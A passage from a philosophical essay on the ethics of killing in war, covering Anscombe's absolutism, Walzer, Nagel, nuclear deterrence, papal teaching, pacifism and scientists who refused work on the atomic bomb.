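Anscombe was not a pacifist, and she thought pacifism encouraged murder by blurring the difference between murder and other killing. In her view, a state may order its servants to fight and even kill rioters and violent criminals, because laws need force to be of any use, and people are miserable without law. It may fight foreign attackers for the same reason. She even thought the plight of the Jews under Hitler would have been a reasonable cause of war. But this authority covers only people who are doing something that has to be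 stopped. A child in an enemy city is not, so the state's reason for killing soldiers gives it no authority to kill her.

*Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik, 2024) reconstructs Anscombe's account of murder partly from unpublished papers. A murderer, on her view, has caused a death and has no answer that clears him of guilt for it. He might have such an answer if he did not know that a drink he served was poisoned, if the death was a side effect of something legitimate, or if he had lawful authority to kill. He can't clear himself of deliberately killing an innocent person by pointing to the good it did. If Alfred kills Betty to save five other people, the five lives are at most a justification for murdering her, and don't show that he did something other than murder. Anscombe did not think that "murder" simply means "wrongful killing". If it did, the rule against murder would only mean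 that we shouldn't kill people when it is wrong to kill them, and nobody could use it to show that an act was wrong.

A definition of murder cannot settle whether murder could ever be justified. Walzer would agree with Anscombe's description, since he calls leaders who kill civilians in a supreme emergency murderers, though in a good cause. But the two disagree about whether anyone should ever commit such a murder.

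Anscombe gives less argument than one might expect for the view that no stakes could justify killing the innocent. *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) says that the point of a strict prohibition is to keep people from being tempted by fear or hope of consequences. Anscombe adds that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to kill the innocent has a corrupt mind, and that she doesn't want to argue with him. Michon takes her to regard the prohibition as needing no further justification. This is not a foolish position, since reasons have to end somewhere in any moral theory. But Walzer also feels the force of the prohibition, and it's hard to believe that a corrupt mind led him to make an exception for 1940.

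### The casualty arithmetic

Anscombe's opponents asked her whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people from some frightful disaster, or a million if a thousand was not enough. They said the bombs had ended the war and probably saved more lives than they took.

Anscombe agreed that an invasion would probably have cost more lives, and that the Japanese might well have massacred their prisoners. But she objected, as Walzer later did, that people who made this calculation took for granted the demand for unconditional surrender. She called the insistence on it "the root of all evil". Truman knew that Japan had twice asked Stalin to mediate. The terms that the Allies announced at Potsdam in July 1945 were mostly vague, and would have let the Allies remove the emperor, to whom the Japanese were loyal.

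She had worked out the principle behind this as an undergraduate, in a pamphlet about the war with Germany that she published with Norman Daniel. Following Thomas Aquinas, she argued that a just war must aim to right specific wrongs, and that the enemy must be able to obtain peace by righting them. A demand for unconditional surrender has no such limit, because it requires the enemy to accept whatever the victors decide. He is therefore likely to go on fighting, and the victors can then blame him for what they do to force him to stop.

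This is a strong reply to Truman's defenders, though historians still disagree about whether Japan's leaders would have accepted any terms the Allies were likely to offer. It is less useful against the doctrine of supreme emergency, which already excludes dangers that a government could end by giving up an unnecessary aim. It also doesn't answer the question about the baby, because someone else may force a terrible choice on a government whose aims are reasonable, and Anscombe can then rely only on the prohibition itself.

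### What a bomber could say to his victims

In *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel took up Anscombe's view and tried to explain why the prohibition should be so strict. He says utilitarians are concerned first with what will happen, and absolutists with what they are doing. An absolutist can still try to bring about the best results, but only by means that don't break the prohibition.

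Nagel's explanation begins with ordinary fights, such as running for office against a dangerous demagogue you can't beat fairly. You might blackmail him over his wife's alcoholism, or let down his supporters' tyres on election day. These methods are illegal and might backfire, but Nagel thinks they are also wrong because they exploit something that happens to be vulnerable and has nothing to do with your reason for opposing him. He concludes that hostility must be aimed at the person who provokes it, and at what is provocative about him.

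The same principle applies in war. If a man is throwing grenades at you, you may shoot him, because your attack responds to the threat he poses. You may not machine-gun his wife and children to distract him, which Nagel calls "Hiroshima on a smaller scale", even if doing so would let you take him alive.

He connects the principle with what an attacker could say to his victim. A rescuer can tell someone he leaves on a sinking ship that he has to save the others. A soldier can say to the enemy he bayonets, "It's either you or me." But nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that he had to burn them to give their government a reason to surrender. That reason has nothing to do with anything the victims have done.

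Nagel recognizes that a utilitarian would be willing to say this to the victims, and would expect reasonable people among them to accept it. He replies that doing something horrible to a person puts you in a special relation to them, and that you may have to justify the act in terms of that relation as well as the act's benefits to the world. He says the idea needs much more development.

This argument captures a real difference between the people a government kills and the people it fails to save. A prime minister who refused to burn Hamburg could tell a Londoner, "I could have protected you only by killing children." The Londoner might be furious, but the prime minister would have taken him seriously in giving that reason. If he did burn Hamburg, he would have a much worse explanation to give a child there. This difference makes it plausible that the prohibition should carry great weight,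 but it's less clear that the prohibition should still settle the matter if he owed the Londoner's explanation to a whole nation being sent to the camps.

Nagel isn't certain of that either, and calls his own view a "somewhat qualified defense of absolutism". He thinks people should keep to the prohibition unless the case for breaking it is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Even then, although they may find they have no choice but to do something terrible, they can't claim it is justified. He says the argument for atrocities is powerful when a strong party threatens to annihilate or enslave a weak one. The weak party may then be in a "moral blind alley", where every course is wrong.

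This resembles Walzer's idea of dirty hands, but Walzer tells his leader to bomb and accept the guilt. Nagel doesn't say which wrong a leader should choose when every option is wrong. He compares the leader to a man who has become engaged to two women and must break his promise to one, though the man got himself into trouble and a government may have done nothing wrong to face such a choice. Philosophers usually assume that if someone ought to do something, he can do it, so there must always be some course that isn't wrong. Nagel is ready to give up this assumption, and says that the world may be an evil place as well as a bad one.

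On Anscombe's view, the prime minister can avoid doing wrong by refusing to bomb. Michon explains that only negative rules can be absolute, because positive ones might require anything. Someone who treated "do whatever you can to avoid car accidents" as absolute might never drive again. But a person can always obey prohibitions by refraining from everything they forbid. The prime minister would therefore do wrong whatever he chose only if refusing to bomb also wronged the people he failed to save, which Nagel thinks is possible and Anscombe denies.

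### Disarming in front of a tyranny

In 1987, three Catholic philosophers, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, applied the prohibition to an actual policy. The United States and its allies were then deterring the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, some of them meant for cities. In the philosophers' statement of the dilemma, quoted in The New York Review of Books, common morality requires the West to oppose the Soviets but "excludes the intent to kill innocents".

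By "common morality" they meant the Jewish and Christian tradition, which includes just war theory and, as *The Crime of Deterrence* (Bishop 1988) explains, certain moral absolutes. They then argued that a government that threatens cities in earnest already intends to kill innocent people if the threat fails. If so, the deterrent is wrong even if nobody ever fires a missile.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez opposed nuclear deterrence without relying on the claim, made by most critics of nuclear weapons, that the world would be safer without them. According to a 1988 review of their book, *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, they thought that giving up the deterrent would almost certainly lead to enslavement under a Soviet regime. They still concluded that Western states had a duty to disarm immediately and alone, and could not keep their weapons temporarily as a step towards mutual disarmament.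 They also concluded that people who worked on the deterrent had to stop cooperating with it.

Grisez had held much the same view since 1970. He said in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence* that nothing the Soviet Union might do could justify the United States keeping its deterrent, and that everyone who shared the intention to kill should repent and help dismantle it.

This is a good test of absolutism because these absolutists accept the worst likely result, but it isn't the hardest possible test. Soviet rule would have been terrible, but many of the people under it could have hoped to outlive it, as eastern Europeans did soon afterwards. Keeping the deterrent also carried some risk of a nuclear war that could kill hundreds of millions of people, so a consequentialist might have wanted to disarm too. But the absolutists' argument would have been the same if the enemy had meant to exterminate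 the West and the deterrent had been perfectly safe.

Other Catholics were hostile to the book. Crisis Magazine's review, *Just Say No*, presented it as the Catholic case for surrender. According to the review, when a committee of American bishops began work on war and peace in 1982, its chairman, Joseph Bernardin, had one ground rule, that the committee would under no circumstances support unilateral nuclear disarmament.

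### What the popes have said

Catholic teaching condemned the destruction of cities well before it condemned the possession of nuclear weapons. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, called indiscriminate attacks on whole cities and their people a crime against God and humanity, but it did not order states to give up their deterrents. In 1982 Pope John Paul II accepted deterrence under the conditions of the time, provided it was a step towards disarmament. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez rejected this kind of interim deterrence. Pope Francis moved closer to their position when he said in Hiroshima in November 2019 that both using and possessing atomic weapons was immoral.

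Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has continued the criticism. In his World Day of Peace message, *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2025), he wrote that nuclear deterrence rests on fear and domination by force rather than on law, justice and trust. In July 2026, The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* reported that he had again contrasted deterrence with the true peace that comes through disarmament. In Paris that September, he called the doctrine of deterrence "mistaken" because it was fuelling a new arms race, according to WVIA's *Pope Leo warns a 'paradise of machines' could undermine humanity* (2026).

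He has also questioned the tradition that Anscombe and Finnis were defending. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on protecting the human person in an age of AI, he wrote that people had too often used just war theory to justify any kind of war. He called the theory "now outdated" but kept the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense", according to *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (USCCB, 2026). *Pope Leo XIV urges world to break ‘ideological and economic chains’* (Anews, 2026) describes a November 2026 speech on the arms race in which he again affirmed governments' right to legitimate defence.

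The complaint that deterrence fuels an arms race is about consequences, so a utilitarian could make it, and someone who accepted it might change his mind if deterrence turned out to keep the peace. Leo's practical advice has also been more gradual than that of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez. National Catholic Register's *Pope Warns Against New Arms Race* (2026) reported that when the New START treaty between the United States and Russia was about to expire in February 2026, he urged world leaders not to let it lapse without a credible and effective replacement. That treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals but left both countries with more than enough weapons to destroy each other's cities. If possession itself is immoral, it is hard to see why a state should wait for a treaty before it disarms, unless the popes think that hasty disarmament would do more harm, which is a reason Finnis, Boyle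 and Grisez would not accept.

### Who pays for a refusal?

Walzer mainly objects that a prime minister who refuses to bomb sacrifices his countrymen as well as himself. Most of them never agreed to it, and some of them are children too.

But bombing also sacrifices people without their consent, and the children of Hamburg had even less say in British policy than the children of London. So Walzer's complaint shows that the prime minister can't treat his refusal as a private act of conscience, but not, by itself, that he should bomb.

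Critics also accuse absolutists of self-indulgence, because they care more about keeping their own hands clean than about other people's lives. Nagel thinks this misunderstands the position. Murder can stain a person's character only if murder is already wrong, so the wish for clean hands can't be the basic reason not to commit it. He also thinks it makes no sense to say that someone was justified in sacrificing his integrity for a good enough cause, because if the act was justified, he kept his integrity.

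Nagel's reply answers the charge about motives. A harder objection is that if murder is so bad, we should be willing to commit one to prevent several. Nagel says that absolutism forbids us to commit murder whatever the consequences, but doesn't require us to prevent it by any means necessary. The best reason for this distinction is probably the victim's claim rather than the agent's purity. A child in Hamburg has a claim against the British that they not kill her. The people Hitler threatens have the same claim against him, and perhaps a claim on the British for help, but it doesn't follow that they are entitled to help that requires killing the child.

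Absolutists add that they are not responsible for what a tyrant does when they refuse. If Britain spares Hamburg and the Nazis later massacre Londoners, the Nazis are the murderers. Stuchlik sets out the account of omissions behind this. If nobody salts the potatoes in a restaurant, the cook is the one who spoiled them, even though a guest could have added salt, because salting them is the cook's job. Similarly, a person is guilty of a death she didn't prevent only if she could have prevented it and had a duty to use the means available. Anscombe holds that there is no duty to use means that wrong someone else, so "I should have to commit a great wrong" is a complete answer to why she didn't prevent the death.

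But protecting the country is the prime minister's job, so he is more like the cook than the guests. If he had left the coast undefended, he could hardly excuse himself by saying that the invaders did the killing. The argument about the tyrant is therefore not enough on its own, and it wouldn't apply at all if the danger were a flood. The absolutist has to rely on the claim that even someone with a duty to protect others may not do so by wronging an innocent person. We accept this in ordinary cases. A surgeon has a duty to save his patients but may not kill a healthy visitor for her organs, even to save five of them. Walzer accepts it too, except when the survival of a people is at stake. The account of omissions shows that an absolutist can refuse consistently, without admitting that she has murdered the people she failed to save, but it doesn't show that Walzer is wrong about the exception.

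Religious absolutists may have a further reason to refuse. Anscombe's husband, the philosopher Peter Geach, thought that people need faith in providence to die rather than break a prohibition. A believer obeys as a soldier obeys a general who can see more of the battle. Michon points out that if God ensures that obedience turns out for the best, the believer is relying on consequences after all. Anscombe held that one could also defend the prohibition on philosophical grounds alone. An unbeliever, though, has no assurance that obedience will turn out for the best, and has to accept that it may make the world worse.

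### The thousandth prisoner

Threshold deontologists hold that the prohibition stops applying at some very high level of harm. Absolutists reply that any specific level would be arbitrary.

Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only when it would save at least 1,000 lives. A tyrant holds 999 prisoners and will shoot them all unless a neighbouring government kills one innocent child. The government must refuse, and 999 people die. But if the guards bring in one more prisoner before the deadline, the government may kill the child, in which case only she dies. Putting one more person in danger would then reduce the number of deaths from 999 to 1.

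It is hard to see why the new prisoner should make such a difference to the child. His life is worth no more than hers. If he were the only prisoner, threshold deontologists would agree that nobody may kill her to save him. Yet she loses her protection when he arrives and regains it if he escapes.

One answer is that the thousandth prisoner counts the same as the other 999, just as the last kilogram on a rope that breaks under 1,000 kilograms is no heavier than the rest. This explains how a small addition can change the verdict, but not why the threshold is 1,000 rather than 100 or a million. It also suggests that a right is just a very heavy weight, so that one killing counts as much as 1,000 deaths.

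That would not quite turn threshold deontology into consequentialism. A consequentialist who gave every killing the weight of 1,000 deaths would kill one innocent person to stop someone else from murdering two. A threshold deontologist would refuse, because she gives special weight to what she does herself. But she accepts that enough lives can outweigh the child's claim, and absolutists think this misunderstands the claim.

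Another answer is that the threshold is vague. Nobody thinks the prohibition stops applying at exactly 1,000 lives. There may be a range, perhaps from several hundred lives to many thousands, in which no clear answer exists. Walzer would also refuse to count lives, since he looks for a kind of disaster, but Statman's point that emergencies differ by degree applies to his view too.

Absolutists can't easily object that a threshold is vague, because Anscombe defends vague lines. When people asked her where she would draw the line between murder and legitimate killing in war, she replied that this was an absurd argument against drawing any line. Some cases are clearly on one side, however many are doubtful. Absolutists also need a limit on the number of deaths they allow as side effects. Nagel says that the civilian deaths from an attack on a munitions plant must not be out of proportion to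 the objective. If 50 deaths are acceptable and 5,000 are not, someone can ask which extra death makes the raid wrong. An absolutist may answer that this number only limits acts that are sometimes legitimate, whereas a threshold makes murder permissible. That difference is important, but it doesn't make the absolutist's own limit any less arbitrary.

A vague line is also easy to misuse, as Nathanson feared. Nagel warns that once officials are allowed to weigh consequences, they will use the usual speculations about freedom and peace to ease their consciences about "a certain number of charred babies". This risk of misuse may be a reason to teach the rule without exceptions, but it isn't evidence that no exception is ever justified.

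Absolutists don't have to choose a number, but they must give the same answer even when the tyrant holds a million prisoners, or everyone on earth except the child and the government. Most people who would protect her when 999 prisoners were at stake would not protect her then. They take the puzzle about the thousandth prisoner to show that the line is hard to place, but they remain sure that it exists. Anscombe would call that certainty the temptation that the prohibition is meant to guard against. She may be right, but she gives people who feel that certainty little reason to distrust it.

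## What do pacifists and the scientists who refused add?

Anscombe and other absolutists think a state may fight but may not kill the innocent. Pacifists think it may never fight, either in principle or in practice. If pacifists are right, Britain was already doing wrong by going to war, before the question of whether it could bomb Hamburg arose.

### Two kinds of pacifism

Some pacifists reject war in principle. Nagel defines pacifism as the view that nobody may ever kill another person, whatever good it would do. Other pacifists would let someone kill in self-defence but still reject every war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism*, the philosopher Michael Allen Fox accepts the hardest consequence of this view, that even military action to protect people from severe and systematic abuses of their rights is unjustified. Fox argues that we should not use immoral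 actions to stop other immoral actions, even ones that may be much worse. But he assumes that it is immoral for a soldier to kill an attacker, which Anscombe denies.

Contingent pacifists concede that a war could be just, but object that modern war always kills too many innocent people. The American philosopher Robert Holmes reasons that killing people is normally wrong, and that war consists largely of killing them in great numbers. Holmes (2016) concludes that there is a moral presumption against war, and that neither just war theory nor the reasons given for recent wars defeat it. Elsewhere he sounds stricter, calling morality and warfare "antithetical", so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions him under absolute pacifism.

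In *Contingent pacifism*, May develops a similar view from within the just war tradition. Narveson explains in a review of the book, also titled *Contingent Pacifism*, that on this view a just war is possible, but very few wars have been just and probably none in the foreseeable future will be.

Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Steven Lee that shows how close contingent pacifists are to just war theorists. Three claims can't all be true: some wars are justifiable, soldiers should not kill or harm civilians, and no war can avoid killing or harming civilians. Just war theorists usually resolve the puzzle with the principle of double effect, reading the second claim as a ban on deliberately attacking civilians. Dumitrescu describes the contingent pacifist as rejecting this solution and counting every civilian death as murder,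 even one caused by a mistake.

This seems too strict, because soldiers driving out an invader would then become murderers if a single shell went astray. Dumitrescu also argues that a pilot who is certain his bombs will kill the people around a munitions factory is using those people as a means. But their deaths don't help him destroy the factory, which would burn just as well if they had all left.

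Contingent pacifists don't need either claim. McMahan, who sets out to refute contingent pacifism in *Pacifism and moral theory*, describes a version on which no cause is important enough to justify killing civilians on the scale that war makes unavoidable. Just war theorists already accept that unintended deaths must be proportionate to the good a war achieves, and these pacifists add only that the deaths are never proportionate.

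Suppose a country can save 20,000 of its people by resisting an invasion, but its shells and bombs will kill 15,000 civilians as a side effect. Many just war theorists would let it resist, especially if its freedom is also at stake. A contingent pacifist may answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so the country should not kill 15,000 people to save 20,000. Both can agree that the invader is a murderer and still disagree about how much weight to give the civilians the country would kill by resisting.

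Walzer complains that this way of thinking leads to a "radical suspicion" of all wars, which appeals to people who don't expect to hold power. He may be right, but people who do expect to hold power have their own reasons to underestimate civilian deaths.

A contingent pacifist would find it much harder to object to resisting an invasion that threatened two million people instead of 20,000. Many contingent pacifists accept that a great enough harm could override the presumption against killing, so they reason much as threshold deontologists do. The war against Hitler is therefore the obvious candidate for an exception. *Pacificism a philosophy of nonviolence*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Holmes as limiting his "pragmatic pacifism" to war in the modern world, partly to avoid discussing the Second World War, which he calls a special case.

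The reviewer, who is sympathetic to pacifism, thinks the war treated as a special case is the one that most needs discussing, because it is the reason most people reject pacifism. By his count there have been about 15,000 wars in recorded history, and it is hard to find another that people agree was just. He also worries that if a just war might come one day, a government has a reason to prepare for it by keeping the armies and weapons that pacifists want to abolish.

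### The war against Hitler

Albert Einstein made the exception openly. For years he had urged people to refuse military service. In the summer of 1933, with Hitler in power, he wrote that if he were a Belgian he would serve, because that would help save European civilisation. He changed his mind six years before his letter to Roosevelt, so fear of a German atomic bomb was not the reason.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, also supported the war against Germany. He called his position "relative political pacifism", meaning that very few wars are worth fighting and that war nearly always does more harm than excited populations expect at the start. Both men still considered themselves pacifists. They were entitled to do so on the contingent view, since they had judged one war to be different from the rest, but a pacifist in principle would say that they had given up pacifism when it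 became difficult.

Pacifists who make no exception reply that war should fairly be compared with organised nonviolent resistance, backed by the money and training that states now give armies, rather than with doing nothing. Walzer (1977) takes this proposal seriously in the afterword to *Just and Unjust Wars*. Nonviolent defence lets the invader in, a radical concession that he thinks no government has ever made willingly. The population then tries to make itself ungovernable through strikes, boycotts and disobedience. The invader can build bases wherever he likes, but he can't rely on the local railways or easily exploit local industry. His soldiers meet sullen and hostile civilians everywhere and never get the release of an open fight. The burdens of the occupation may eventually outweigh its benefits.

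Walzer says that people who could count on an invader's restraint would have no reason to fight, because a political struggle is better than a war even when victory is uncertain. He knew of no case in which civilian resistance had made an invader withdraw, but he points out that no people had ever trained for it as soldiers train for war. There has been at least one encouraging case since he wrote. In 1990–91, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unarmed Lithuanians turned back Soviet troops.

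The Soviet government of 1991, however, was much less willing to massacre civilians than Hitler's was. Walzer thinks nonviolent defence depends on this kind of restraint. The resister in effect appeals to noncombatant immunity, telling the soldier that he must not shoot her because she is not shooting at him. A soldier who rejects that rule can shoot her, and an army of such soldiers can arrest the leaders, torture suspects and send whole districts to camps. Walzer cites George Orwell, who doubted that Gandhi's methods could work in a country where opponents of the government disappear in the night and are never heard of again. He also quotes the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who thought that nonviolence embarrassed many of Hitler's generals but only made Hitler want to trample on what he saw as weakness.

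Even so, unarmed people achieved some things under German occupation. In 1942 most Norwegian teachers refused to join a compulsory Nazi union, and the collaborationist government gave up the plan after arresting about a thousand of them. In October 1943 Danes hid most of their country's Jews from a round-up and took more than 7,000 of them by boat to Sweden. These cases fit Walzer's judgment that civilian resistance can keep an occupier from reaching particular goals but does not expel him. The Danish rescue also depended partly on a warning from a German diplomat, and nobody can plan on that kind of help. In Poland, where the Germans were ready to kill on any scale, a general strike would not have saved the Jews.

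Walzer is most critical of people who recommend nonviolence to the victims of such a regime. He says Gandhi advised the German Jews to commit suicide rather than fight back, and he can't understand why people should turn violence on themselves instead of on their murderers. He also objects to writers who urge civilians to keep resisting whatever happens to them. They ask as much as a general who tells his men to fight to the last, and the general asks it only of soldiers. Walzer thinks nonviolence against an enemy without scruples is either a disguised surrender or a way to uphold a community's values after a military defeat. He doesn't despise the second, and cites the Czechoslovaks' resistance in 1968 as brief but memorable.

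Nonviolent defence relies on strikes and disobedience, which are useless against bombing because a bomber's crew needs nothing from the people below. But Walzer observes that invaders who meet no armed opposition have no reason to bombard cities. If Britain had let the German army in, it would probably have been safe from a German atomic bomb, but it would have been policed by the Gestapo. British Jews would not have been safe, and Frisch and Peierls, who were both Jewish refugees, could hardly have accepted such a policy.

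### Does pacifism make war worse?

In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) argues that pacifism has done great damage to people who don't believe it. On her account, pacifists teach that all killing in war is wicked. Most people respect this as an ideal but don't think a country can live by it, so they conclude that any war will involve them in wickedness. Once they have accepted that, they see no reason to stop at killing soldiers. They no longer distinguish between "the shedding of innocent blood and the shedding of any human blood".

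She compares this with an imaginary Christian rule against owning property. People would admire the rule but go on owning things. Since they had already failed to be perfectly honest, they would swindle one another as much as was convenient. In her view, a mistakenly strict rule can lead people to justify monstrous acts.

The psychology is believable, but Anscombe names no minister or bomber commander who reasoned this way. Her own history of the bombing suggests other causes. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, she recalls that Roosevelt asked the warring states in 1939 to promise not to attack civilians, and that Britain agreed, with the reservation that it would attack them if the Germans did. She then describes propaganda in Britain that presented modern war as indivisible, so that anyone who bought a postage stamp or grew a potato was contributing to the war effort. Pacifists were not responsible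 for this propaganda or for Trenchard's plans for the air force. Anscombe claims only that pacifism had a share in the result.

Pacifists don't have to reject the distinction between soldiers and civilians either. They can believe that it is wrong to kill a soldier and worse to kill a child, just as someone who thinks all theft is wrong can still think it worse to rob a beggar than a bank.

Pacifists' main reply to Anscombe is that armies have not respected the distinction in practice. Her pamphlet cites a letter from a Dutch correspondent, who told her that the British had bombed the dykes of Zeeland to trap retreating Germans and that hundreds of people, who were Britain's allies, had drowned. Pacifists argue that a war which kills people like these is wrong whether or not anyone intended their deaths. Some add that it is disingenuous to call deaths unintended when everybody knows they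 will happen. Others doubt that the distinction is the right one even when armies respect it, because many enemy soldiers are conscripts who are no more responsible for the war than farmers are.

Anscombe can answer the point about conscripts, since by "innocent" she means people who are not harming anyone, and a conscript with a rifle is harming people. She has more trouble with the historical record, and she concedes much of it. She writes that wars have mostly been "mere wickedness on both sides" and that a life of military service is probably a bad one. A contingent pacifist would say much the same. But she thinks this doesn't show that fighting is always wrong, just as the viciousness of most rulers doesn't show that governing is always wrong. She also denies that modern weapons make massacre inevitable, because Henry V's war in France had more massacres than Napoleon's wars. If some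 armies have behaved much better than others, the rule must be possible to follow.

This answer is fair when soldiers are using rifles and tanks. It doesn't help anyone who wants to drop an atomic bomb on a city, because no amount of care by the crew would spare the people who live there. Anscombe and the pacifists therefore agree about Hiroshima but disagree about whether it is always wrong to fight in a war.

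### Refusing to take part

People who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about what to do. The reviewer of Holmes's book gives the example of the American abolitionists, who all condemned slavery. Some withdrew from any part in it, some went into politics, and some took up arms. The bomb scientists divided similarly. Rotblat, who had joined the project out of fear of Hitler, left when that fear had gone, while Szilard stayed and petitioned the president.

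Rotblat's departure shows that a scientist could act on his conscience even in a secret wartime laboratory. It did not stop the bomb, which his colleagues tested less than seven months later. People who stay in such a project often say that someone else would do the work if they left. Whether this excuses them depends partly on how many others could replace them.

Suppose a bomb project needs 100 physicists and 300 capable ones are willing to join. If one physicist refuses, another will take her place and the bomb won't be delayed. A consequentialist may conclude that her refusal is pointless, or even harmful if her replacement has fewer scruples. By the same reasoning, joining does nothing to protect her country from Hitler, since the project would have had its 100 physicists without her. So she can't claim both that she had to join to stop him and that refusing would have made no difference.

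If only 90 capable physicists are willing, each of them matters, both to the bomb and to the defence against Hitler. The situation in 1940 was closer to this, when very few people understood how a bomb might work and a short memorandum by two of them helped start the British project. A refusal would have had the greatest effect then, when the reasons for going ahead were strongest. By the end of 1944 those reasons had mostly gone, but a single scientist could no longer hold up the work.

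Absolutists think that if the work itself is wrong, it doesn't matter how many others would do it. When a firing squad shoots an innocent prisoner, each member can say that the others would have killed him anyway. If that were an excuse, nobody would be to blame for his death. Absolutists can also use Anscombe's account of intention to defend someone who refuses. She says that if someone goes to prison rather than do a certain thing, no reasonable person will say that he intended to lose his job, although he knew he would. By the same reasoning, a physicist who turns down a post doesn't intend a less scrupulous colleague to fill it.

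A refusal can still have an effect if other people hear of it and refuse too. Some pacifists say that their refusal is purely personal and implies no criticism of those who serve. A scientist who refuses because the weapon will murder innocent people can hardly say the same, since her reason applies equally to everyone in the laboratory. If enough of her colleagues agreed with her, the project would run out of replacements. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had little chance to hear his reason, because the security officers made him keep it to himself.

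## Is building such a weapon as wrong as using it?

A physicist who refuses to work on a weapon because it will be used to murder innocent people treats that work as part of the murder. But Anscombe defended a rule against killing, and separating uranium in a laboratory kills nobody. Anyone who condemns the physicists who accepted such work has to explain why the people who make a bomb share in the wrong of using it.

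Using a weapon of mass killing involves at least five kinds of act: researching whether it is possible, building it, possessing it, threatening to use it, and using it. Each act makes the next one possible but not inevitable, and different people usually do them. Frisch and Peierls did research in Birmingham, more than a hundred thousand people in the United States worked on building the bomb, and Truman approved its use.

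Using a weapon of mass killing is worse than building one, regardless of when the wrong begins. It might begin with the building, if the weapon is useful only for massacre, or only when a government intends to use it. It might even begin with the research, if the design will eventually reach people who will use it. Walzer condemns the nuclear threat, but he has no doubt that killing millions of people is worse than threatening to kill them.

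### What the bomb is for

In the chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* that follows *Supreme Emergency*, Walzer recalls that until the late 1950s most people thought of atomic bombs as forbidden weapons, like poison gas. Military strategists then argued that an army's choice of targets matters in war, not its choice of weapons. Walzer agrees. A soldier can use a rifle to stop an invader or to murder a prisoner, so we blame the person who aims it and not the gunsmith. If atomic bombs are like rifles, the physicist has made something with lawful uses, and other people are to blame for the unlawful ones.

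A few pages later Walzer denies that nuclear weapons are like rifles. Owning a rifle is innocent because nobody can tell from the rifle what its owner will do with it. He says the bomb is "designed to kill whole populations" and deters an enemy only for that reason.

These two claims can both be true. The first is about what makes an attack wrong, and an atomic attack on a fleet in mid-ocean would have a permitted target. The second is about why people want the weapon. Walzer argues that governments could not, in practice, limit nuclear weapons to permitted targets, for two reasons. One is the number of bystanders who would die. Henry Kissinger, then an academic strategist, had compared limited nuclear war to war at sea, where nobody lives, but Walzer points out that Kissinger imagined fighting such a war in Europe. The other reason is escalation. Once a bomb aimed at a military base has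 destroyed a city, the other side will have to aim at a city to keep its own threats believable. A nuclear weapon small enough to avoid both problems would do little that ordinary explosives can't, so an army would have no reason to use it.

The point about escalation assumes that both sides have the bomb, which was not so in 1945, and the point about bystanders depends on where the target is. So if an indiscriminate weapon is one that cannot be, or is not meant to be, aimed at combatants alone, the atomic bomb isn't indiscriminate in every possible use. Blunt (2023), in *The terrible ethics of nuclear weapons*, says that using one could never be ethical, but his argument supports a slightly weaker claim. He says there is "almost no scenario" in which noncombatants would not foreseeably die, and he counts ten civilians killed at Hiroshima for every soldier.

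Frisch and Peierls had seen most of this in 1940, when they warned about civilian deaths but still wanted the bomb as a counter-threat. They did not discuss the difficulty that the deaths they hoped to avoid, which made the bomb unsuitable for attack, also made it useful as a threat. If Hitler had known that Britain would drop its bomb only on warships, he would have had much less reason to spare London.

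They also misjudged the Allies' willingness to use such a weapon, according to The Generalist Academy's *The atom bomb memo* (2022). They were writing only about Britain, but Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in 1943 that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945.

The bomb's makers therefore can't claim that they made a neutral tool and other people misused it, because they knew it was for killing the people of a city, or for threatening to. That doesn't prove that they did wrong, since the threat might be permissible even though carrying it out would not be.

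### Meaning to do it

The American Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey wrote that "whatever is wrong to do is wrong to threaten", provided that the person making the threat means it. By this reasoning, if bombing cities is murder, a sincere threat to bomb them is murderous.

Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend when nobody dies on the roads because every driver has found a baby tied to his front bumper. He thought this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly. Walzer agrees with Ramsey's verdict on nuclear threats but thinks the comparison is poor. The babies would suffer terribly, while the people of Moscow and New York lead normal lives and seldom think about the missiles. On the other hand, no driver wants or plans to kill the baby on his car, but deterrence depends on people who are ready to kill.

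Walzer imagines police who try to prevent murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. Suppose the threat works and they never have to kill anyone. They may hate the policy and hope never to carry it out. Walzer says we would still condemn them for committing themselves to murder.

The police have a conditional intention, which is an intention to act only if something happens. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez relied on the wrongness of such an intention when they told the West to disarm. The underlying rule is that it is wrong to intend to do what you know to be wrong. Gregory Kavka (1978) named it the Wrongful Intentions Principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, and he admits that it looks obvious. If a man is loading his gun to kill his neighbour when the neighbour dies of a heart attack, the man is no better than a murderer. He is hardly any better if he has resolved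 to shoot the neighbour at the next insult and the neighbour happens to stay polite.

Kavka then describes a case in which he thinks the principle fails. He calls it a special deterrent situation, and it arises when a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, he will probably have to intend to harm innocent people if the attack comes.
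2. This intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The harm from the attack and the harm from the retaliation would both be very large and about equal, or the retaliation would do less.
4. If the attack came anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The first condition means the defender can't just bluff, perhaps because the enemy has spies or because too many people would have to know. Kavka expects few real cases like this, since bluffing usually has some chance of working. But he notes that writers on nuclear strategy often say deterrence succeeds only if the defender really means to retaliate.

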